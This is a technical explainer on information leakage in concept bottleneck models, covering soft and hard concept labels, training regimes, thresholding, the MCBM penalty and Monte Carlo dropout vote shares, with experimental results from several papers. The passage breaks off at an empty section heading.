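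Mahinpei and colleagues demonstrated the effect with two concepts whose true values gave no information about the label. They removed every 4 and 5 from the training and test images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, keeping equal numbers of odd and even digits. The concepts were "is 4" and "is 5", and the label was whether the digit was even. The true concept values were therefore (0, 0) for every image, and a label predictor that used them could only guess, with an expected accuracy of 50%. When they trained a concept predictor first and then trained a label predictor on its two probabilities, the label predictor reached 69% accuracy.

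They computed the first principal component of the digit images, the direction along which the images vary most, to see what the probabilities contained. An image's position along this direction alone predicts whether the digit is even with 86% accuracy. The "is 4" output had a correlation of −0.72 with this position and the "is 5" output −0.67, so the two outputs in effect carried a rough measurement of the image's general shape.

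This explanation needs qualifying because the set-up, taken literally, gave the concept predictor no positive examples of either concept, so it had no real boundary between 4s and other digits to learn. It only had to output low numbers for every image, yet those numbers still varied in ways that reflected the digit. That makes the result more worrying, since a concept predictor can leak even when it has learned almost nothing about its concept.

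Soft labels can carry information about the class even when the concepts are meaningless. In an experiment on the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7, Mahinpei and colleagues drew random planes through the space of pixel values and defined each concept by which side of a plane an image fell on. Soft labels predicted whether the digit was even with 59% accuracy using one random concept, 83% using ten and 92% using a hundred. Their advantage over hard labels for the same concepts grew from 3 to 14 percentage points, although the hard labels also did better than guessing.

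The digit experiment shows that a concept's estimated probability can help predict the label even when the concept itself is unrelated to it. So if the estimated probability of "increased tremors" in a CBM helps predict Parkinson's disease, that does not necessarily mean tremors and the disease go together in the data. Mahinpei and colleagues suggest comparing how well soft and hard labels perform, and revising the concepts if the gap is large. In their toy example, shoppers buy acidic grapefruit and small apples. About half of each fruit sells, so "is grapefruit" and "is apple" don't predict sales, but "is acidic grapefruit" and "is small apple" predict them perfectly. If the soft label for "is apple" helped predict sales, that would suggest the concept needs splitting.

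### What independent training changes

Independent and sequential training use the same concept predictor, so the soft labels are identical and hold the same extra information. Ragkousis and Parbhoo's formula, I(y; ĉ | c), measures leakage from the soft labels alone, so by that formula both models leak equally. The models differ in whether the label predictor has learned to use the extra information. In independent training, the label predictor is trained only on zeros and ones. For cats and dogs, its training data would consist of (1, 1) paired with "cat" half the time and "dog" the other half, which would not teach it to multiply a difference of 0.04 by 200. Suppose its weights on fur and tail differed by 4 because of other animals in the data, and that it gave both animals 0.5 when the outputs were equal. The shifted outputs would then change a cat's probability from 0.50 to 0.52.

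So independent training largely avoids the problem, but soft estimates can still carry extra information. In the single-concept experiment of Margeloiu and colleagues, the independent model and the oracle use the same label predictor, but the independent model feeds it soft estimates and the oracle feeds it the true concept values. The soft estimates gave a lower error for six of the ten concepts, by up to 0.05. The true values of these knee concepts are steps on a scale, whereas an estimate can fall between two steps, and that extra detail may bring the predicted severity closer to the truth.

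Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that independent training may be the only regime under which a CBM works as intended. It lowers accuracy, and the loss grows when the concepts leave out something important. As Espinosa Zarlenga removed concepts from CUB, the species accuracy of independent models fell more than that of soft CBMs that were freer to leak. However, part of the advantage of sequential training over independent training is legitimate, because adjusting to the concept predictor's errors doesn't require hidden information about the species, so the accuracy gap between the two regimes isn't by itself a measure of leakage.

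### What later measurements confirmed

The 2021 experiments established the idea with small networks and, in several cases, synthetic data. Four years later, Parisini and colleagues tested jointly trained models more systematically on three synthetic datasets, CUB and a set of skin-lesion images. Their scores compare how much each predicted concept reveals about the label, or about the other concepts, with how much the true concept reveals. Information about the label generally appeared more important than information about other concepts because it more closely tracked the damage to interventions.

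Leakage fell as λ rose, as expected from the cat-and-dog arithmetic, but levelled off before reaching zero. When λ was about 10 or higher, some models learned the label poorly and others began to leak more again, so raising λ indefinitely does not fix leakage. Removing concepts increased leakage in 14 of the 15 combinations of dataset and λ compared, consistent with the missing-concept experiment.

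Parisini and colleagues also identified a cause of leakage that the earlier papers had not isolated: a label predictor too simple for the task. Suppose the label is positive when exactly one of two concepts is present. No weighted sum of the true concept values can express this rule. But a joint model can output (0.1, 0.1) when neither concept is present, (0.99, 0.49) or (0.49, 0.99) when one is, and (0.6, 0.6) when both are. Every value is on the correct side of 0.5, and the sum exceeds 1.3 exactly when the label is positive. The concept set is complete in this example, but the units still have to carry extra information for a linear predictor to work. When Parisini and colleagues added such interactions between concepts to tasks with a linear label predictor, leakage increased in 7 of 9 comparisons.

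Later work has added less evidence for the sequential case. Havasi and colleagues found that their soft sequential models, like most of their joint ones, got worse as they received true concept values, while soft independent models improved. Parisini and colleagues cite the 2021 experiments for sequential leakage and did not measure it, but they argue that it matters for a popular recent kind of CBM. In these models, a language model proposes the concepts, an image-text model such as CLIP scores how well each one matches the photograph, and a label predictor learns from the scores. This is sequential training with soft labels, and the scores may well reflect other information about the photograph. That is hard to test because few such models come with true concept labels.

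### Why calibration does not remove the leak

Calibrating the probabilities is not enough to prevent leakage. In the long-beak example, the probabilities are already perfectly calibrated, but they carry a full bit of information about the species, while the ticks carry only about 0.11 bits. The difference, about 0.89 bits, is leakage.

Recalibrating a badly calibrated model doesn't remove this extra information either. Temperature scaling and most similar methods pass each score through a strictly increasing function, which never gives two different scores the same output. For example, dividing the logits by 2 would turn 0.73 and 0.98 into 0.62 and 0.88, and a cutoff at 0.8 would then separate them as the cutoff at 0.9 did before. The mutual information with the label is therefore unchanged, so I(y; h(ĉ)) = I(y; ĉ) for any such function h, even when each concept has its own function.

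The equation describes how much information is present, but not how easily a label predictor can use it. In the cat-and-dog example, a label predictor that received logits could get the same result with a weight of 9 instead of 200, because 0.93 and 0.97 are much further apart as logits (2.59 and 3.48). Mahinpei and colleagues saw a similar difference in a task with two input features and three mutually exclusive concepts. The true concepts predicted the label with 74.5% accuracy. A sequential model reached 95.9% when its concept predictor output unrestricted scores and 89.5% when it output sigmoid probabilities. A network that used the two features directly reached 99.3%. When they plotted the unrestricted scores, the points formed a slightly bent copy of the original data. The sigmoid squeezed that copy and made the boundary between the labels harder to learn.

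Parisini and colleagues likewise found that joint models leak more with logits than with probabilities, even at the best λ for each. This is consistent with the equation because they trained the two kinds of model separately instead of rescaling the outputs of one model.

A function removes information only if it gives the same output for different scores. Some calibration methods do this. Histogram binning, for example, sorts the scores into intervals and replaces each score with the observed frequency in its interval. With an interval from 0.9 to 1, the cats and dogs in the example would get the same score. The long-beaked birds at 0.73 and 0.98 would still get different scores unless the intervals were much wider. With only two intervals, below and above 0.5, binning keeps the same information as thresholding.

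## What a binary bottleneck guarantees, and what still gets through

A label predictor that receives only hard labels gets the same 1 whether the concept probability was 0.93 or 0.97, so the shift that separated cats from dogs has no effect. Lockhart and colleagues therefore describe leakage as occurring with soft labels, but other researchers report that hard labels leak too. Much of the disagreement comes from using "leakage" for several different problems, only some of which a threshold prevents.

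### What follows from passing only zeros and ones

K hard labels can form 2^K different patterns. A variable with N possible values has an entropy of at most log₂ N bits, so the labels together carry at most K bits about the photograph. The label predictor cannot add information, so the species prediction also carries at most K bits. A soft label has no such limit in theory, though one stored as a 32-bit number could carry up to 32 bits.

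The cutoff also guarantees that two photographs with the same true concepts can have different hard labels only if at least one label is wrong. If every hard label is correct, the true concepts determine the hard labels, so the leakage I(y; ĉ | c) is zero.

A label predictor with binary inputs can also be written as a finite table. With three concepts, the table has eight rows, which a person can check. With 112 concepts, it has about 5 × 10³³ rows, so in practice people inspect a compact version, such as a list of weights or a decision tree. Each split in that tree can test only whether a concept is present, not whether its probability exceeds 0.95.

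Even so, training covers very little of the table. On CUB, an independently trained label predictor is trained on at most 200 patterns, because each species has one set of voted concept labels. In Havasi and colleagues' independent model, about half the test photographs had at least one wrong concept, so the label predictor must often extrapolate to patterns absent from its training data.

Interventions also become simpler. A person changes a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0, the values the label predictor was trained on, and doesn't have to choose a logit. Confirming a correct label changes nothing, whereas in the soft cat-and-dog model it could reverse the prediction. However, the label predictor must have been trained on binary values, and adding a threshold to a finished soft model does not retrain it.

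### Why the number of bits prevents little

Identifying one of 200 equally common species takes log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits. The 112 hard concept labels in CUB can carry up to 112 bits, far more than enough to encode the species. If the class is yes-or-no, a single hard concept label can encode it.

Concept accuracy gives a tighter limit. If a fraction e of the hard labels is wrong, the errors can carry at most K × h(e) bits, where h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability e. With K = 112 concepts and the 3.4% error rate of Koh and colleagues' independent model, the limit is about 24 bits. The error rate would have to fall to about 0.8% for the limit to drop below 7.6 bits. Real errors may carry much less than the limit.

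Errors can carry information even if nothing in training rewards it. Suppose that, in the beak example, annotators had ticked "long beak" for only 40% of the first species instead of 73%, and for 98% of the second as before. A well-trained concept predictor would output 0.40 and 0.98, which thresholding would turn into 0 and 1. That hard label would identify the species every time, even though it would be the wrong concept label for 40% of the first species and 2% of the second. The best guess from the annotators' own ticks would be right only 79% of the time.

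### Random concepts that predict the label

The usual evidence that hard labels leak comes from the random planes that Mahinpei and colleagues used as concepts for predicting whether a digit is even. These are the average accuracies over ten runs:

| Random concepts | Hard labels | Soft labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% |
| 5 | 72.2% | 80.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
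| 50 | 78.2% | 89.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

Hard labels for concepts that mean nothing to a person predict the label fairly well. Their accuracy levels off at about 78%, compared with 50% for guessing and 99% for a similar network that received the pixels.

How Mahinpei and colleagues chose the planes probably explains much of this. For each plane, they gave every pixel a random weight between 0 and 1 and checked whether the weighted total was below a random cutoff. With 784 pixels and no negative weights, the total mostly reflects how much ink the digit contains. The even digits in this set, 0 and 6, usually take more ink than 1 and 7. A hundred such concepts are roughly a hundred cutoffs on the same scale, so together they give the amount of ink quite precisely. Meaningful concepts can do this too. Yes-or-no labels for "beak longer than 2 cm", "longer than 3 cm" and so on would together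 give an approximate beak length.

Whether this counts as leakage depends on the definition. If the hard labels match the true values of the random concepts, then I(y; ĉ | c) is zero, because the concepts themselves contain the information. The experiment does show that good label accuracy is not evidence that a set of concepts is meaningful, even when the concept labels are binary.

Later papers have summarised the finding in opposite ways. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) says that research from 2021 showed hard labels leak significantly more than soft ones. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, cite Mahinpei and colleagues as showing that hard labels leak, but less than soft ones. The table supports Makonnen and colleagues, since soft labels gave higher accuracy at every number of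 concepts.

### A remedy that fixes the label step

In *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models*, Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) take the random-concept result as evidence that hard CBMs need repair. Their model, SupCBM, tries to keep irrelevant concepts out of each prediction. For every class, GPT-4 lists five visible parts and six descriptions of each part, such as "pointed" for a beak. For each training image, an image-text model then picks the two best-matching descriptions of each part from the correct class's list, which gives ten positive concept labels per image.

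SupCBM replaces the trained label predictor with a fixed table of zeros and ones that records which concepts belong to which class. A class's score is the sum of its concepts' probabilities. If cats and dogs both have only "fur" and "tail", their scores are equal whatever the probabilities, which blocks the leak in the cat-and-dog example.

However, it does not block leakage through concepts that belong to only one class. Suppose "whiskers" is on the cat list alone. The training loss includes a label loss, which rewards a high "whiskers" probability for every cat, even one facing away from the camera. The concept labels encourage this too, because an image can receive a positive label only for concepts on its own class's list. A network that recognised the animal could therefore do well without finding any whiskers. Sun and colleagues argue that their design eliminates leakage because only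 class-specific concepts can separate two classes. But that does not ensure that the probabilities of those concepts, which are soft labels despite the paper's title, reflect the concepts alone.

SupCBM reached 86.0% accuracy on CUB and 89.2% on CIFAR-10, about the same as a classifier that uses the underlying image features directly (86.4% and 88.8%). This is good performance, but it would also be expected if the concept units passed on most of the class information in the features.

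Sun and colleagues measured leakage by removing the most important concepts and recording how quickly accuracy fell, treating a faster fall as a sign of less leakage. SupCBM's accuracy fell fastest on both datasets. A model with random "concepts" still had about 90% accuracy on flower photographs after losing the most important 10% of them. But SupCBM scores each class by adding up a short list of concepts and uses no other inputs, so its accuracy might drop quickly even if those concepts leaked. The comparison didn't include a hard CBM, so it doesn't show how much one leaks or whether SupCBM leaks less.

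### Training through a threshold

In joint training, the label loss has to influence the concept predictor, and a threshold prevents this. Training adjusts each weight according to its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with that weight. Moving a logit from 0.40 to 0.41 leaves its hard label at 1, so the label loss stays the same and its gradient is zero. At the cutoff, the hard label jumps and the gradient is undefined. The concept predictor would therefore learn only from the concept loss, as in sequential training.

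A straight-through estimator avoids this problem by passing the hard label forward to the label predictor but treating the threshold as a smooth function, such as the sigmoid, when it calculates gradients. Suppose the logit is 0.4 and the gradient of the label loss with respect to the hard label is 0.5, so a lower label would reduce the loss. The true gradient with respect to the logit is zero, but the straight-through gradient is 0.5 times the slope of the sigmoid at 0.4, or about 0.12. If each training step subtracts a tenth of the straight-through gradient from the logit, the logit falls below zero after a few dozen steps and the hard label changes to 0.

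Gumbel estimators use random noise instead. They draw a number u between 0 and 1, add ln(u/(1 − u)) to the logit, divide by a temperature τ and apply the sigmoid. The probability that the result is above 0.5 equals the concept's original probability. As τ shrinks, the result approaches a random 0 or 1 drawn with that probability. For example, a logit of 0.4 and u = 0.35 give 0.45 at τ = 1 and 0.10 at τ = 0.1. This smooth value has a usable gradient, but if the label predictor also receives it during training, the predictor learns from soft labels again. A common variant therefore gives the predictor the rounded value and uses the smooth one only for the gradient.

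Both methods let the label loss reach the concept predictor, which restores the reward for leakage. In the cat-and-dog example, the model could lower the "tail" probability of every dog from 0.95 to 0.49. Cats would then have the hard labels (1, 1) and dogs (1, 0), which is enough to separate them. The label loss would fall from 0.69 to almost zero, while the concept loss would rise by 0.66 per dog, or 0.33 per photograph on average. This lowers the total loss whenever λ is below about 2, compared with about 1,500 for soft labels. Thresholding therefore rules out this leak over a much wider range of λ, but Koh and colleagues used λ = 0.01 for birds and 1 for knees, both of which are low enough for the leak to reduce the total loss.

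This type of leak is easier to detect because it produces wrong concept labels, but an average can still hide it. Suppose a model with 112 concepts uses eight of them as a binary code for 200 species. If each code digit matches the true concept about half the time, roughly four labels per photograph are wrong, an error rate of 3.6%. That is close to the 3.1% to 3.4% Koh and colleagues measured for ordinary bird models. The similarity doesn't mean that their models used such a code, but it is a good reason to check each concept's accuracy separately, which would clearly show eight concepts at about 50%.

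Some evidence suggests that joint training pushes concepts across the cutoff. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez trained joint models on computer-drawn shapes, using ten concepts for shape, colour, size and position. The label was one of five classes based on shape and colour.

| λ | Label accuracy | Thresholded concepts that are correct | Label accuracy after swapping concept predictors |
|---|---|---|---|
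| 1 | 100% | 98.5% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 56.6% | 26.1% |
| 0.01 | 99.6% | 51.6% | 20.5% |

In the last column, each label predictor receives its concepts from a model that started from a different random point. At λ = 0.01, label accuracy is near the 20% expected from guessing, so each model had developed its own code. These private codes were not necessary, because the true concepts were sufficient for the task. The models passed probabilities to the label predictor, so the experiment only suggests what might happen when training through a threshold.

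Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez reduced the problem by training each concept predictor with five label predictors at once and randomly hiding a fifth of the concepts from each. Accuracy after swapping rose from 26% to 49% at λ = 0.1, but only from 21% to 27% at λ = 0.01.

### Correct labels from the wrong evidence

A concept predictor can also give correct labels for the wrong reason. Suppose it infers leg colour from a bird's plumage and is always right. Its hard labels equal the true concepts, so leakage is zero, but a user who believes the model used the legs is mistaken. Conversely, in the original long-beak example, the soft labels leak the species even if the concept predictor uses only the beak. Thresholding stops that leak but doesn't stop a concept predictor from inferring leg colour from plumage.

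Margeloiu and colleagues made saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect an output, for photographs where the models predicted the concept correctly. The maps for "wing pattern", "leg colour" and "bill shape" all missed the named part, and three methods of calculating them gave this result. Experiments that change the image give more direct evidence.

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a concept's predicted probability changes when the input is altered outside the concept's local region, which is the smallest part of the input sufficient to determine the concept. On CUB, blacking out the relevant body part changed the probability by 0.113 on average, while blacking out an unrelated part changed it by 0.107. In one example, hiding a bird's tail did not change the prediction for tail colour. The gap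 was wider on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with concepts such as "bowl", where the changes were 0.144 and 0.095.

The CUB result is unsurprising because the species vote assigns a tail colour even when the tail is out of the frame. But Raman and colleagues found a similar weakness in drawings of triangles and squares whose shapes were independent of one another. For each concept, they searched for the image change outside its local region that altered its probability most. The probability moved by an average of at least 0.4 in every network and over 0.9 in the deepest ones, all of which had perfect concept accuracy. These image changes were deliberately constructed, however, and simply blacking out a different shape moved the probability by only about 0.05 in the deepest model.

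With ordinary images, when Raman and colleagues included more of the possible combinations of concepts in the training data, a concept's probability depended less on which other concepts were present. Thresholding may also hide small effects, because a probability change of 0.1 often leaves the hard label the same. But a change of 0.9 will usually flip the label, and thresholding doesn't make the concept predictor use the right part of the image.

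Swapping concept predictors doesn't test for this problem either. If all the predictors infer tail colour from the body, they are interchangeable and equally misleading. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez give a similar example, in which wings always appear against a blue background and the background becomes evidence for "wings". Disagreement between predictors is still informative. For one photograph of a groove-billed ani, a black bird, five predictors put the probability of grey legs at 0.02, 0.59, 0.97, 0.03 and 0.99, which thresholding turns into two 0s and three 1s. The model wrongly identified the bird as a shiny cowbird.

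### Whether thresholding is an ad hoc bottleneck

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) argues that the standard design has a more basic flaw, because its training loss requires each concept unit to contain enough information to predict its concept but does not require it to exclude other information. The paper calls thresholding an "ad-hoc" information bottleneck because it removes the extra information only after the unit has encoded it. The 0 or 1 that reaches the label predictor may be free of that information, but the unit's value before the threshold is no easier to interpret.

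They also object that thresholding requires yes-or-no concepts. Wing colour, for example, becomes a separate concept for each colour, so the model may label a wing as both entirely red and entirely black. Setting only the most likely colour in each group to 1 would prevent that contradiction, but it would not fix the poor calibration they found in separate yes-or-no predictors.

Their alternative, the minimal concept bottleneck model (MCBM), adds the penalty γ Σⱼ (zⱼ − tⱼ)² to the training loss. Here zⱼ is the value of unit j, the target tⱼ is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. Cats and dogs both have fur, so the penalty pulls the "fur" unit towards 3 for both, and any difference between the two values increases the loss. Under the assumptions of Almudévar and colleagues, reducing this penalty lowers an upper limit on I(zⱼ; x | cⱼ),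 the information that the unit holds about the photograph beyond its own concept.

Training also adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each unit, which makes small differences hard to detect. If the model added this noise to the logits in the cat-and-dog example, comparing the two units would identify the animal only about 74% of the time.

To test the method, Almudévar and colleagues left out some factors that help determine the label and measured how much information the units carried about them. They used two sets of artificial scenes, MPI3D and Shapes3D, and photographs including CUB. The table first gives the share of uncertainty about the omitted factors that the units removed beyond what the true concepts explain, then label accuracy. The two binary models pass on hard labels and account for dependencies between concepts.

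| Model | MPI3D | Shapes3D | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CBM | 28.1%; 99.9% | 18.1%; 100% | 3.8%; 77.6% |
| Autoregressive binary model | 28.2%; 24.2% | 18.4%; 29.7% | 3.9%; 75.5% |
| Stochastic binary model | 24.3%; 24.2% | 21.8%; 29.7% | 3.6%; 73.5% |
| MCBM, low γ | 10.7%; 92.7% | 2.5%; 100% | 3.4%; 78.3% |
| MCBM, high γ | 0.0%; 24.9% | 0.0%; 30.1% | 2.4%; 73.5% |

In the artificial scenes, the penalty with a high γ removed all measurable information about the omitted factors from the units. Almudévar and colleagues measured the binary models before the threshold, which is why these models appear no better than a standard CBM on this measure. The label predictor never receives those pre-threshold values. Its accuracy fell to about 24% on MPI3D and 30% on Shapes3D, almost the same as with the strictest MCBM, which suggests that thresholding kept the extra information out of the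 prediction just as effectively.

The low-γ results are harder to reconcile with the claim of a true bottleneck. On Shapes3D, the units contained little information about the omitted factors, yet label accuracy was 100%, far above the roughly 30% that the concepts seem to support. The units may have encoded the label itself, which this measure does not track directly. Gains were also small on photographs, where the difference on CUB was within the variation between runs and the share on CIFAR-10 fell only from 18.5% to 17.6%.

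It is fair to call the cutoff "ad hoc" because it doesn't come from the training objective, but the guarantee that the label predictor receives only a binary pattern is exact. The MCBM penalty instead encourages each unit's value to reflect little besides its concept, and how well this works depends on γ and the data.

Both approaches made interventions more reliable. On CIFAR-10 and CUB, correcting several concepts could increase the error of a standard CBM, while the binary models largely avoided this. MCBMs with a low or medium γ improved most, especially when some concepts remained uncorrected. All the methods performed almost identically on AwA2, a set of animal photographs where every model's units held little information about the omitted factors.

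## Averaging thresholded predictions with Monte Carlo dropout

Thresholding stops the label predictor from using the difference between 0.93 and 0.97, but it also hides the difference between 0.51 and 0.99. Lockhart and colleagues propose a method meant to hide only the first kind of difference. They run the concept predictor many times with small random changes, threshold each run, and pass on the fraction of runs in which the concept counted as present. For example, a concept counted as present in 80% of runs gets 0.8.

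### How the method works

The random changes come from dropout, a training technique that switches off a random selection of a neural network's neurons at each step so the network can't rely too heavily on any one of them. Normally all the neurons are on when the trained network makes predictions. Monte Carlo dropout keeps switching neurons off at random during prediction, so the same photograph gives a slightly different output on each pass.

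Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed Monte Carlo dropout as a way to estimate a network's uncertainty with little computation. They showed that training with dropout approximates a Bayesian model, which keeps a range of plausible networks instead of a single best one. Each pass with dropout on then acts as a random draw from that range. In one experiment, they rotated a handwritten 1 in steps and passed each image through a digit classifier 100 times. The classifier labelled two of the rotated images as a 5, but its scores for them varied so much between passes that Gal and Ghahramani would have expected a person to be asked for the label.

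For a CBM, the method of Lockhart and colleagues has four steps:

1. Train the concept predictor with dropout.
2. Leave dropout on and pass the input through the concept predictor T times, which gives T probabilities for each concept.
3. Threshold each probability at 0.5.
4. Average the zeros and ones for each concept, and give these averages to the label predictor.

If pⱼₜ is the probability of concept j on pass t, the label predictor receives the vote share

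vⱼ = (1/T) Σₜ 1[pⱼₜ > 0.5],

where 1[...] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Gal and Ghahramani mention a close relative, the variation ratio, which is the share of passes that disagree with the most common answer.

The order of the steps affects the result. Lockhart and colleagues also tested a version that averages the probabilities without thresholding them. The table below compares the two versions for three invented birds, with five passes each.

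| Probability of "pointed beak" on each pass | Average probability | Vote share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55, 0.70, 0.45, 0.62, 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.8 |
| 0.91, 0.96, 0.93, 0.89, 0.96 | 0.93 | 1 |
| 0.97, 0.98, 0.95, 0.97, 0.98 | 0.97 | 1 |

The average probabilities still distinguish the second bird from the third, as ordinary soft labels would. The vote shares are the same for those two birds, but they show that the first bird's label is uncertain. Averaging the probabilities before thresholding would give all three birds a 1 and hide that uncertainty again.

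More passes make the vote share more precise. With 10 passes, the vote share can take only 11 values, and its standard error is about 0.13 for a concept that would get 80% of the votes in the long run. Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 passes to draw their graphs but found that about 10 gave a reasonable estimate. Lockhart and colleagues do not report the number of passes or the dropout rate (the fraction of neurons switched off).

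### Four sets of clusters

The method was tested on four artificial datasets in which each input is a point on a plane. Each dataset has one concept and a yes-or-no label. Knowing the true concept does not help predict the label, so accuracy well above 50% must come from something other than the true concept.

The Blobs dataset isolates leakage. It has four round clusters of points. The concept is absent in the two lower clusters, centred on (−1, −2) and (1, −1), and present in the two upper ones, centred on (1, 1) and (−1, 2). From bottom to top, the clusters' labels are 0, 1, 0 and 1. A concept predictor can easily find the line between the lower and upper pairs. But each pair has one cluster near that line and one farther away, with different labels, so a concept probability that varies with distance from the line reveals the label.

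In NoConceptBlobs, no point has the concept, as in the digit-parity experiment of Mahinpei and colleagues.

OverlappingBlobs tests whether a method preserves uncertainty. Points with label 1 lie in regions where the concept is clear. Points with label 0 come from clusters that lie on top of each other, one with the concept and one without, so a point's position doesn't show whether it has the concept. A hard concept label for these points is close to random, but a method that preserves the uncertainty can use it to recognise label 0.

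AmbiguousBlobs is a milder case. It moves the two inner clusters of Blobs to (1, −0.25) and (1, 0.25), where they overlap slightly. According to the paper's text, both clusters have label 1, so a slightly uncertain concept prediction should indicate that label. But the labels printed beside the centres are 1 for one cluster and 0 for the other. The text is probably right, because soft labels reached 99.5% accuracy on this dataset, which would be very hard if points with different labels overlapped.

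The concept predictor was a network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons. For the label predictor, Lockhart and colleagues used a nearest-neighbour rule, which finds the three training points whose concept values are closest to those of the new point and predicts the label that most of them have. This rule has no training step that could go wrong, and it can use a difference as small as that between 0.930 and 0.931 if the labels differ between those values. Its accuracy therefore indicates how much usable information the concept values contain, which may be more than the linear layer of an ordinary CBM would use.

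### Results on all six datasets

They repeated each experiment 20 times on the clusters and 10 times on two versions of the digit task, one without the two digits that the concepts name and one with them. The table shows average label accuracy.

| Dataset | Soft | Averaged soft | Hard | Averaged hard (vote share) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blobs | 0.856 | 0.837 | 0.495 | 0.497 |
| NoConceptBlobs | 0.981 | 0.979 | 0.474 | 0.487 |
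| AmbiguousBlobs | 0.995 | 0.998 | 0.486 | 0.595 |
| OverlappingBlobs | 0.997 | 0.993 | 0.519 | 0.952 |
| Digits, two left out | 0.673 | 0.649 | 0.505 | 0.502 |
| Digits, all included | 0.642 | 0.627 | 0.596 | 0.598 |

On Blobs, NoConceptBlobs and the reduced digit task, soft concept labels predict class labels that the concepts carry no information about. Averaging the soft labels over many passes barely lowers the accuracy, while thresholding each pass reduces it to chance. The full digit task fits the same pattern. If all ten digits are equally common, two true concepts such as "is 3" and "is 4" determine the class label for 20% of the images, and the other 80% must be guessed, which gives 60% accuracy. Both thresholded methods come within half a percentage point of this, whereas soft labels exceed it by about four points.

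On OverlappingBlobs, the vote share recovers about 90% of the accuracy that a single threshold loses. This is the best evidence for the method, although one of the 20 runs reached an accuracy of only 0.698. Whether a gain from using uncertainty this way counts as leakage depends on how leakage is defined.

The recovery on AmbiguousBlobs is much smaller, about a fifth of the gap between hard and soft labels. The improvement of 0.109 is probably real, since it is about seven times its standard error over 20 runs. A rough calculation suggests that 20% to 30% of the points with label 1 had split votes. The rest were far enough from the boundary for every pass to agree, which made them look the same as points with label 0.

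That shortfall may have arisen because the vote share didn't reflect uncertainty that the soft labels did, or because there was little uncertainty to reflect. If the clusters overlap only slightly, a good concept predictor should be nearly certain about most of their points, and a classifier using soft labels could reach 99.5% accuracy because those labels encode distance from the boundary, as they do on Blobs. Comparing the vote share with the true probability of the concept at each point would show which explanation is right, which would be easy because the clusters are artificial.

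These datasets are also small. The lowest and highest accuracies that Lockhart and colleagues list for the clusters are all multiples of 1/159, so each test set probably had 159 points. With so few points, the accuracy of guessing would vary by about four percentage points between runs.

### When the vote share leaks

Lockhart and colleagues conclude that thresholding each pass removes the leaked information and preserves the ability to reason about uncertainty. The results support each half of this claim, but on different datasets. On the four datasets meant to show that leakage disappears, the vote share performs almost exactly like a single threshold. That would happen if nearly every vote was unanimous, in which case these tests provide little evidence about what split votes reveal. On the two datasets where votes clearly split, the label was designed to depend on the uncertainty, so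 extra accuracy counted as a success.

None of the experiments tests a case where votes split but the split should not help. The full digit task comes closest, because a badly written 9 can look like a 4, and a split vote on "is 4" could then reveal that the digit is odd. Using the vote share gained only 0.2 percentage points on this task, well within the variation between runs. But few handwritten digits are that ambiguous, so such a leak would hardly affect the average.

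There is good reason to expect one, because the vote share is a number between 0 and 1 that rises and falls with the input near the boundary, as a soft label does. Lockhart and colleagues do not analyse this, but a simple model illustrates it. If dropout makes a concept's logit follow a normal distribution across passes, with mean m and standard deviation s, then with many passes the vote share approaches Φ(m/s), the probability that a standard normal variable is less than m/s. The next table applies this to the three-concept bird from earlier.

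| Concept | Average logit | Hard label | Vote share, s = 0.1 | Vote share, s = 0.5 | Vote share, s = 1.7 | Soft label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black wings | 2.2 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Pointed beak | 0.4 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Striped belly | −1.4 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.20 |

When dropout has little effect on the logit, the vote share is practically a hard label. When s is about 1.7, the vote share is practically the ordinary soft label, because the normal CDF Φ(m/1.7) has nearly the same shape as the sigmoid. So in this model, the amount of dropout noise determines where the method lies between hard and soft labels.

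In the long-beak example, the two species had probabilities of 0.73 and 0.98, or logits of about 1.0 and 3.9. With s = 1, the first species would get about 84% of the votes and the second nearly all. After 20 passes, a label predictor that checked whether the vote was unanimous would identify about 98% of the birds, whereas one using the annotators' own ticks could identify at most about 63%. With s = 0.1, both species would get every vote, which would remove the leak but also any sign that the concept is less certain for the first species.

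Extra passes can make the leak worse. In the cat-and-dog example, the probability of "fur" was 0.97 for cats and 0.93 for dogs. With s = 2, about 96% of the votes would be 1 for cats and about 90% for dogs in the long run. Ten passes would identify the animal about 65% of the time, a hundred passes about 88%, and a thousand more than 99.9%. With few passes, random error partly hides the difference between the animals, so a designer who adds passes to estimate uncertainty better removes that protection. With s = 0.5, nearly every vote would be 1 for both animals, and even a thousand passes would almost never separate them.

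The model assumes that dropout noise has the same spread everywhere, which may not be true in practice. *Confidence-Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) cites experiments in which Monte Carlo dropout gave fairly uniform uncertainty across the inputs, which would make the model a fair approximation. But *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout* (2020) calculates that in a very simple network, the spread grows in proportion to the output. If concept logits behaved like that, points farther from the boundary would also have noisier logits, and the vote share would reveal less about distance than the table suggests. The dropout rate and number of passes are unreported, so it is hard to tell how well the results on the clusters would apply to another network.

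### What a split vote measures

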